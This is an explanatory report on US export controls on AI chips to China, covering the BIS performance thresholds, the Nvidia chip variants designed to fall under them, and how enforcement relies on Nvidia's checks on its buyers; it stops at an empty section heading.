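# US export controls on AI chips to China, and Nvidia's part in enforcing them

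## What are the controls, and what are they for?

The United States restricts the sale to China of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, imposed the restrictions in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly under Presidents Biden and Trump. Anyone who wants to ship a listed processor to China must first get a licence, and for most of these processors BIS refuses by default. The United States also restricts the sale to China of the machines that make advanced chips, because China could otherwise use them to make its own.

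Nvidia, an American company, sells most of these processors, so the controls depend heavily on what it designs, whom it sells to, and what it checks before a sale.

### What an AI chip does

A large AI model is a long list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the results and repeats the process through many layers. Few of the multiplications within a layer depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes long before an ordinary processor, which does a few at a time. Such a chip is called an AI chip, an accelerator or a GPU (graphics processing unit, because the design grew out of video-game hardware). Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the chip deliver the weights fast enough to keep it busy.

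Developers need the chips to train models and to run them. In training, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next word of a passage, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeats this across trillions of words. Running the finished model, called inference, computes answers without changing the weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two.

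A shortage of chips limits how large a model a company can train and how widely it can offer that model. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice might manage 40 percent of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 475 years to train the model, while ten thousand would need between two and three weeks. Inference, or running the trained model, takes little computation for a single answer but a great deal for a hundred million users.

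More compute, meaning more total calculation, has tended to produce more capable models. Since about 2020, researchers have found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, weights and data together, with each further improvement requiring several times more than the last. Lower error translates less predictably into useful skill, and better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of skill. Even so, the leading developers have kept buying more compute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. After four years at that rate, the largest runs would need about 300 times as much compute.

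McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls, also claims that compute is the only part of AI in which the United States leads, and that China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. Talent and algorithms are hard to measure, so the ranking is open to dispute. But it helps explain why Washington chose to control chips, which officials can count and customs officers can stop.

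### Few suppliers at each step

Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, design chips but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the leading chips of both. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. All of these manufacturers depend on specialised equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Tokyo Electron of Japan and a handful of American firms supply much of the other equipment.

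A government that can give orders to a few companies at any one of these steps can restrict the whole supply, because a buyer who loses one supplier has no comparable alternative. The US government tried this before it had written a general rule, and covered most of the market by notifying two companies, Nvidia and AMD. They were told in late August 2022 that certain chips now needed a licence for China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls* (2022).

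The leverage has limits. ASML and Tokyo Electron answer to the Dutch and Japanese governments, which have their own export policies and commercial interests. Cutting off a customer also gives that customer a reason to find or build another supplier. In comments on the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it shared the concern about controls the United States imposes alone, but it kept the controls.

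### How an export control works in law

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the executive branch the power to control exports. BIS exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of controlled goods. The October 2022 rule added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. Performance thresholds determine which chips fall under 3A090. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the intended use.

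A licence requirement still allows the sales that officials approve. How much trade gets through depends on the review policy, the standard by which they judge applications. Officials are expected to refuse applications under a presumption of denial and grant them under a presumption of approval, while case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS chose a presumption of denial for AI chips going to China in 2022. An administration can therefore allow or block a trade by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled goods. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the Trump administration allowed case-by-case sales to Chinese customers of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip now two generations behind the company's newest, while keeping it on the list.

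US export controls can apply to the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan because of the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that BIS can claim authority over a foreign-made item, even one with no American parts, if it is the direct product of American software or technology, or of a plant whose essential equipment is American. An advanced chip factory can hardly operate without at least one of these.

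In October 2023 BIS also extended the licence requirement to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) says the aim was to stop purchases through foreign subsidiaries and branches. The same rule required licences for exports to more countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, where BIS would presume approval unless the customer was Chinese. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries under the licence requirement before the latest changes.

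The headquarters test has proved less settled than its wording suggests. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms require licences, and Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports a dispute over whether a gap had ever existed. The rules on renting were even less clear. The 2023 wording covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that it did not expressly mention renting out computing time on chips in a third country. BIS addressed that practice directly only in November 2026.

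BIS keeps the Entity List, a register of named foreign parties to whom sales need a licence. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on it. In 2022 BIS tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations on the list, including four that were listed because officials believed their supercomputers supported nuclear explosive work. A company can also be listed because inspectors cannot reach it. Under a 2022 policy, if a host government delays an inspection for 60 days, BIS puts the company on a separate Unverified List, and another 60-day process can move it to the Entity List.

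BIS can do most of this quickly. It has issued the main chip rules as interim final rules, which bind companies before the agency has considered public comments. It defended its haste in 2022 by pointing out that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

A new administration can drop these rules as quickly as the last one made them. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion of the rule, describes its three tiers: free access for the United States and 18 close partners, conditional access for most other countries, and no access for China and other arms-embargoed states. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme, but the rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, until a new rule formally rescinded most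 of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure during that time which parts still applied.

The Commerce Department can block or allow advanced chip exports without input from Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, and lawmakers of both parties now want some of that power back. A scandal at Nvidia strengthened their push. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026 after admitting an affair with an executive whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump intervened. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) adds that the Justice and Commerce departments were already investigating whether buyers of Nvidia chips had illegally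 sent them on to China. Huang then told a House inquiry under oath that some chips had ended up there, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, though none was yet law.

### The stated aims

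The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a military reason for the controls in 2022. In the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it accused China of using advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics", to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens. BIS repeated the charge in the accompanying press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). In *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024), it again listed military uses, such as radar, signals intelligence and jamming.

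Yet the licence requirement covers every buyer in China, from video-sharing companies to missile institutes. BIS justifies this breadth by citing military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between the defence industry and civilian research and business. Older controls on what Americans could support abroad generally applied only if a person knew of a prohibited use. BIS argued that fusion made prohibited uses too hard to tell from permitted ones. It made this argument about chipmaking, but the argument applies at least as well to AI chips, because the same processor can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, and the seller can't tell from the sale which it will be used for.

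Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, had set out a more ambitious aim three weeks before the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he named computing, including microelectronics and AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. The United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such fields, but for advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, 2022). That means a lead over China's companies as well as its army. BIS moved some way towards this aim in 2023, when it added that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve weapons.

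The Trump administration has added the aim of getting the world to build on American technology, which is in tension with denial. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping sensitive technology from those who would threaten national security ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). On this view, selling Nvidia chips to a customer keeps that customer from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. McGuire traces the December 2025 decision to approve H200 sales to China partly to the fear that Huawei was becoming a serious rival, a fear he thinks mistaken. Still, Trump has repeatedly backed keeping Blackwell, the generation after the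 H200, out of China.

### Three goals and how to test them

A chip control might be meant to deny China's military advanced computing, to slow Chinese AI in general, or to slow Chinese chipmaking. Officials often don't distinguish between these goals, but it helps to do so because the same event can be a success for one and a failure for another.

If the goal is to deny military use, the controls should be judged mainly by who holds the chips and what they do with them, rather than by China's total supply. A weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred chips, while a leading AI developer wants tens of thousands, so a policy that cut China's supply by 90% could still leave the laboratory with all the chips it needs.

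To judge whether the controls are slowing Chinese AI, one would add up the compute that Chinese developers can use, including what they rent or smuggle, and then measure how far their best models trail American ones. That gap would have to be compared with the gap that would exist without the controls, which nobody can observe.

The controls' effect on Chinese chipmaking can be judged by how many AI chips Chinese factories make and how good those chips are. Restrictions on chips and restrictions on chipmaking equipment may have opposite effects on this measure. Barring ASML from selling its best machines to China limits the chips Huawei can have made, but barring Nvidia from selling chips there gives Huawei a protected home market, with the customers, revenue and engineering feedback that brings. This is Huang's standing argument against the controls. Large sales of H200s would give Chinese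 AI developers more compute, but might also take orders from Huawei. Whether such sales are a mistake depends in part on whether Washington worries more about Chinese AI developers' access to compute or about Chinese chipmaking.

### Main dates, October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them | Bureau of Industry and Security |
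| October 17, 2023 | BIS tightens the chip thresholds and extends licensing to more countries and to Chinese-owned firms anywhere | Mondaq |
| April 4, 2024 | BIS publishes clarifications of the 2023 rules | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2, 2024 | BIS adds 140 organisations to the Entity List and tightens controls on chipmaking equipment | Mondaq |
| December 2024 | Washington places HBM under export control | McGuire |
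| January 2025 | BIS issues the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| Late 2025 | Congress drops the Gain AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers first, from the defence bill | The Business Times |
| December 8, 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will approve H200 sales to China | McGuire |
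| May 31, 2026 | BIS confirms that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms need licences | Tech Times |
| November 12, 2026 | Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive | Nash |
| November 19, 2026 | A rule on remote access to chips in overseas data centres takes effect | Morrison Foerster |
| November 23, 2026 | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang | Nash |
| November 30, 2026 | Nvidia announces that it will require some cloud customers outside the US to use software that can locate its chips | Eastland |
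| December 1, 2026 | Huang concedes under oath that some Nvidia chips reached China | The Business Times |
| December 3, 2026 | The last lawmaker whose consent was needed agrees to put three chip bills into the defence bill | Eastland |

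## How does the rule decide which chips may be sold?

BIS sorts chips by a score. An exporter calculates it from the peak speed that the manufacturer advertises and compares it with the limits in entry 3A090. BIS has written two versions of this test, in October 2022 and October 2023. After each one, Nvidia released chips for China that fell just inside the limits and kept the capabilities that the test didn't measure.

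### The 2022 test: speed and connections

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be one that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more in total, counting both directions across all its connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded traffic between the chip and its working memory from that total.

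Because the rule multiplies a chip's speed by bit length, a manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting its speed at a different bit length. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to multiply, so a chip that can do 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can typically do about 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and the score is 4,800 either way. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

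BIS seems to have based the limits on the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2020. The A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections (Nvidia's own chip-to-chip wiring) carry 600 GB/s. The performance limit is just below the A100's score, and the bandwidth limit is exactly 600 GB/s. The H100, with 1,979 trillion operations a second and 900 GB/s, was far over both limits.

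### The A800 and H800

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia's chips needed to fail just one. Nvidia cut the NVLink rate of the A100 and H100 to 400 GB/s and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, describes the chips inside as basically identical to the originals. The H800 was also much slower than the H100 on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need but AI models don't.

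The slower links hurt training less than one might expect from their speeds. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results, but how much they exchange depends on how engineers divide the work. If several chips each hold a slice of every layer, they must combine their partial sums before any of them can start on the next layer, which requires very fast links. If each group of chips instead holds a whole copy of the model and processes its own batch of text, the groups need to pool their corrections only once per step. Engineers can mix the two arrangements to suit the hardware. They can also have a chip send one set of results while it calculates the next, so the transfer adds little time.

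An H800 was therefore somewhat less efficient than an H100 in large clusters, but it calculated just as fast. By late 2023 Chinese companies were training models on H800s "without any significant problems", according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. The AI developer DeepSeek was one of the companies that used them.

### The 2023 test: total speed and speed per area

In October 2023, BIS said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It removed the transfer rate condition from entry 3A090, as National Law Review and the law firm Baker McKenzie both note. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new text of the entry has no such condition. A chip could now be controlled for its speed alone, and the A800 and H800 needed licences.

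BIS also tidied up the score. Companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry and that they couldn't tell how to count them. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old product with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These steps make up nearly all of an AI model's computation. Data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Under the 2022 wording, the output's bit length counted too, so on a literal reading, a chip that multiplied 8-bit numbers but kept its running total in 32 bits would have scored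 four times as high.

The speed on the H100's data sheet already includes the doubling, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, 3,958 trillion, for matrices in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, but BIS counts only the speed on full matrices.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining smaller chips to get a forbidden amount of computing power. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia cut that design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which a limit of 4,800 on TPP alone would allow. But each would still have a density of 19.4, so the 2023 rule bars them. A designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap,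 older silicon to the package, because only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.

The two measures together produce two tiers. For a chip designed or marketed for data centres, they work out as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of a sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence (3A090.a) |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence (3A090.a) |
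| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS (3A090.b) |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS (3A090.b) |
| Anything lower | | Outside 3A090 |

Exporters can send lower-tier chips to China without a full licence application if they notify BIS first and have a written purchase order. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale and can refuse it. This exception does not cover military buyers or uses.

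Chips not meant for data centres, such as gaming chips, fall outside 3A090 if their TPP is under 4,800, and need only advance notice if it is higher. A computer containing even one controlled chip is also controlled. BIS refused a commenter's request to exempt civilian computers with a single such chip, because buyers could then get the chips by ordering them already installed.

Comparisons can be confusing because the rule has several TPP thresholds. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the threshold. That is right for the 1,600 threshold, which applies to dense chips like these, but they are at about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

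### The H20

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, described the new designs as "perfectly straddling the line." The H20 uses the H100's large die with most of its arithmetic capacity removed. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its speed as 296 trillion operations a second. At 8 bits, that comes to 2,368 TPP, about 1 percent under the 2,400 line. Dividing by the die's area, 814 square millimetres, gives a density of 2.9, under the 3.2 at which a chip of that speed enters the lower tier.

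Nvidia needed the big die to stay under the density limit, because at 2,368 TPP, any die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have had a density of 3.2 or more. A seller who wants to stay near the top of the permitted range therefore has to use a very large, expensive die and leave most of it idle.

Here is how five Nvidia chips fare under the two tests:

| Chip | TPP | NVLink rate (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
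|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free |

Once BIS stopped counting the transfer rate, Nvidia restored it in full. Neither test measured memory, and Nvidia also equipped the H20 with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory that delivers 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for the standard H100.

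The H20 is a poor substitute for the H100 in training. A chip in training processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights from memory, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can train, and 6.7 H20s are needed to match one H100. A training run that would take 10,000 H100s under three weeks would need about 67,000 H20s to finish in the same time, and probably more, because larger clusters lose more time to coordination.

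When a chip runs a finished model for one user, its speed depends mainly on how fast it can read memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token, the chip has to read every weight once and do about two operations with it. The H20 reads memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens a second. That uses about 8 trillion operations a second, less than 3 percent of what even the H20 can do. The H100 has slower memory, so it produces about 48 tokens a second, and its extra computing power goes unused.

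SemiAnalysis estimated that one of the new chips for China, evidently the H20, would run language models over 20 percent faster than the H100, which is close to the result of this calculation. The advantage depends on how the operator uses the chip. When many users share it, the chip can read the weights once for all of them, and its arithmetic speed starts to matter. On the same simplified figures, the H100 becomes faster at a little over 40 simultaneous users. The H100 also processes long prompts much faster, because a chip can process a prompt's tokens together. A Chinese company could still run a chatbot well on H20s, and by October 2025 Washington had begun requiring a licence for the H20 as well.

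### Why a chip made in Taiwan falls under American law

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a shipment from there to Shanghai never enters the United States. BIS claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. In 2022 BIS wrote two new versions of the rule, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and widened an existing version that applies to 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List.

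Under the version for advanced chips, a chip made in Taiwan that meets the 3A090 limits and is bound for China needs the same licence as one shipped from California. The 2023 rule extended this requirement to chips bound for the wider group of countries where exports need a licence, and to buyers headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

The foreign direct product rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design themselves. China's many chip designers have depended on American design software and on factories such as TSMC's. Since 2022, a Chinese company that uses certain American software to design an advanced chip has needed an American licence to send the design abroad for manufacture. A foreign factory that knowingly makes a chip from an unlicensed design also breaks the law.

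A factory making a chip to a customer's design may not know how fast the chip will run, so it can't easily work out the TPP. In 2023 BIS gave factories a cruder sign to look for. An order raises a red flag if the customer has its headquarters in China and the chip will sit with high-bandwidth memory in a product with more than 50 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The factory must resolve this warning before it goes ahead, and it must assume that a licence is probably necessary unless it can establish that the chip scores under the limits.

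A technical threshold works only if the factory knows who its customer is. If a buyer hides its identity, the factory never checks whether the threshold applies. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced dies in violation of the controls, and that TSMC, which made them, faced a possible fine of $1 billion.

### How large a gap the thresholds leave

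Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released up to 2025. For each version of the rule, they compared the highest TPP on sale in the United States with the highest that Nvidia could export to a restricted country, assuming everyone complied. The top chip in the United States was the B300, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 56,000, judging from the study's ratios. Under the 2022 rule, the ratio would have been 3.54 to 1. Under the limits in force in 2025, with the H20 as the best exportable chip, it was 23.6 to 1. It fell back to 3.54 to 1 when Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200.

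Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the two lower figures match. The figures match because the H800, which the 2022 rule allowed, and the H200 have the same type of logic die running at the same peak speed. By the measure that BIS chose in 2023, approving the H200 reversed all of that year's tightening.

The ratio of 23.6 compares single chips at peak speed, and a Chinese buyer's actual disadvantage could be larger or smaller. A buyer can compensate for weaker chips by buying more of them, and the H20 was cheaper than the B300, so the gap per dollar was 5.16 to 1 (2.57 for the H200). The disadvantage is even smaller in some cases when running models, because the B300's memory is only about twice as fast as the H20's. But a cluster with many more chips needs more electricity, networking and engineering to reach the same result. The estimate also assumes that there is no smuggling and that no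 company outside American control makes a comparable chip.

The thresholds did not change between 2023 and 2025. The worldwide scheme of January 2025 repeated them and included a separate test for high-bandwidth memory, which by then also needed a licence if it moved more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its package. That test applies to memory sold on its own but not to memory already mounted beside a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with memory that a Chinese chipmaker could not have bought separately.

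### Does a fixed line defeat itself?

Critics of the thresholds object that manufacturers can learn from a published number exactly how good a chip they may sell. Nvidia announced the H20 almost as soon as the 2023 rule came into force, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*. IFP, which thinks Washington updates its rules too slowly, points out that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. Chips sold before such a block stay in China and keep working for years.

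A company that redesigns its product to meet a limit is doing what the limit requires. When a commenter told BIS in 2023 that exporters' compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, BIS answered that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". Nvidia's engineers also follow the rules as written. The H20 has 85 percent less total processing performance (TPP) than the H100, which is a large concession if TPP is what matters. For both the H800 and the H20, BIS's choice of what to measure did more harm than its use of a fixed limit. With the H800, BIS had measured something engineers could work around. With the H20, it had measured what matters for training but left out what matters for running models.

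A vaguer standard, such as a ban on any chip "useful for advanced AI", would be harder to design around. It would also leave Nvidia unsure which sales were legal, and companies had already complained that the 2022 rule was too complicated to follow. The lower tier of the 2023 rule is a compromise between the two approaches, because officials see sales of chips just under the main threshold before they happen. This helps little when a designer can aim below the lower tier as well, as Nvidia did with the H20. BIS can also require a licence for a particular chip by writing to its maker, as it did in August 2022. It can add new measures too, such as memory speed, which it included in the January 2026 ceilings for chips it would consider licensing.

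If the performance threshold stays fixed, it becomes stricter over time relative to what Americans can buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the best chip becomes more than four times as fast in three years. A fixed threshold also catches more products that nobody meant to control. BIS foresaw this for gaming chips and wrote the exclusion for them partly to slow it down.

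As the limits fall behind newer chips, the pressure to grant exceptions grows. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) examined a chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China, with half the power and half the price of the B300. Even this chip would have been more than twelve times as powerful as the H20. Trump turned it down, but the case shows how far Nvidia's ordinary range had moved beyond the 2023 limits.

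A performance threshold also loses its purpose once the target country can make chips that exceed it. Del Sozzo and colleagues rate the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which puts the Ascend well above the 4,800 threshold. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, however. They doubt that any gap the controls create will last, and cite Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad during the industrial revolution. The precedent is suggestive but loose, because a skilled mechanic could memorize how a spinning machine worked, whereas a modern chip factory needs equipment that comes from several countries and that few firms know how to build.

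Entry 3A090 also applies its thresholds to each chip separately, so changing the numbers wouldn't limit how many permitted chips a buyer may collect. In 2023 BIS asked for ideas on hardware that would limit the size of a cluster. Its example was a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data with one another at full speed but send it outside the group at no more than 1 GB/s. The chips would authenticate one another with tamper-proof keys. A laboratory could train small and medium models on such a group but couldn't join many groups together to train a very large one, and BIS might then exempt the product from the controls.

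## Why does enforcement depend so much on Nvidia?

A chip's score helps determine whether a sale needs a licence, but it doesn't show who is really buying. American law gives the company shipping the chip the first responsibility for finding that out before it ships. Nvidia sells most of the chips, and BIS has too few people to repeat the checks for every sale. If Nvidia checks its buyers carelessly, officials may not find out until after the chips have gone.

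### What an exporter must do

Before shipping a product abroad, Nvidia has to classify it by working out its TPP and performance density and deciding whether it falls under entry 3A090. It then has to establish where the product is going, who will receive it, who owns the recipient and what the product will be used for, and check the names against the Entity List. If the sale needs a licence, Nvidia applies to BIS and waits for a decision. Otherwise, it ships the product without any official reviewing the sale.

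If a seller is wrong about who the buyer is, the government may therefore never learn of the sale. Under the 2023 rule, a seller needed a licence to ship an H100 to Shanghai or Riyadh, but needed one for Singapore or Malaysia only if the buyer was Chinese-owned. A seller who mistook a Chinese-owned buyer for a Singaporean one would not apply for a licence.

Even where a sale needs no licence, the seller breaks the law if it knows that the buyer will send the chips on to China illegally. The regulations count awareness that this is highly probable as knowledge, and BIS may infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoided finding out. A seller that notices a red flag must ask further questions and hold the shipment until it has a satisfactory answer.

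Without a red flag, however, BIS's general guidance lets an exporter rely on what a customer says without verifying it, so enforcement depends heavily on what counts as a red flag. In May 2025 BIS published a list of red flags specific to AI chips, including a customer that had never bought such chips before October 2022 and a data centre that could not confirm it had the power and cooling for the servers it was ordering. A seller who sees either one can no longer rely on the customer's signed promise.

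BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a sale for shipping without a required licence, even if the company didn't realise it needed one. A wilful violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. BIS also reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, which encourages them to disclose sales that officials might never have found.

### Orders to a single company

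BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by writing to it. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the company needs a licence once BIS informs it that a product, a buyer or a use poses a risk. Nvidia and AMD received such letters in August 2022. In April 2025 BIS used the same power to require licences for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, a comparable chip for China, although both fell outside the published thresholds.

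A BIS letter takes effect immediately, without a public comment period. BIS can apply it to a chip that a designer has just altered to fall below a threshold, so it is the quickest way to respond to the kind of redesigns that followed the 2022 and 2023 rules. But a letter binds only the company that receives it. BIS doesn't normally publish these letters, so outsiders learned of the H20 requirement when Nvidia told its investors.

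Letters from BIS work well against chip designers because so few companies design these chips. BIS could hardly write to the hundreds of distributors, integrators and data-centre operators who handle the chips later.

### What BIS can check for itself

BIS enforces export controls on chips as well as machine tools, chemicals, aircraft parts and many other goods. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2025. Nvidia takes in that much in under four hours, based on its revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

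In 2025 BIS had between 500 and 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. One officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia. These officers visit buyers to check that goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. In a busy year BIS completes roughly 1,500 such checks across all products and countries, and it can't do them in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

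Nvidia has far more money to spend on checks than BIS does. Nvidia (2026) reported $1.35 billion in sales, general and administrative costs for the quarter to July 26, 2026, about seven times BIS's annual budget. These costs cover much more than compliance, and Nvidia doesn't publish what it spends on screening buyers, but it could hardly blame weak checks on a lack of money.

The government has powers that more money would not give Nvidia. BIS can subpoena records and draw on intelligence reports, customs officers can seize a shipment, and the Justice Department can prosecute. Nvidia can ask to inspect a customer's warehouse and refuse further sales if the customer says no. The government can investigate a suspicious sale better than Nvidia can, but it often needs someone in the trade to notice the sale first.

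### Nvidia's share, and the other gatekeepers

The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, 98 percent of the total. That figure is old, and it overstates Nvidia's share of all AI computing because it leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It better reflects what a smuggler could buy, because Google and Amazon have kept most of those chips in their own data centres. In 2026 Nvidia still "dominates the market" for chips that train and run AI, according to NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026).

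AMD has the same duties as Nvidia for the chips it designs. It sells less than Nvidia, so it is a smaller source of supply, but if only one of the two companies carried out a check, a buyer it turned away could try the other.

TSMC has little influence over who buys a finished Nvidia server, but it is the main gatekeeper for chips designed by Chinese companies, which Nvidia never handles. After Huawei obtained dies from TSMC through shell companies, BIS tightened the requirements for chip factories. Under a January 2025 rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process falls under 3A090. The factory can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

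Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn build Nvidia's chips into computers. A company that exports a server containing a controlled chip must classify the machine, screen the buyer and apply for any licence required. A distributor in Malaysia that sends the server on to another country has the same duties. American law applies to each of these sales, but BIS has much less practical power over a small foreign distributor than over a company listed on an American stock exchange.

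### What Nvidia can see after a sale

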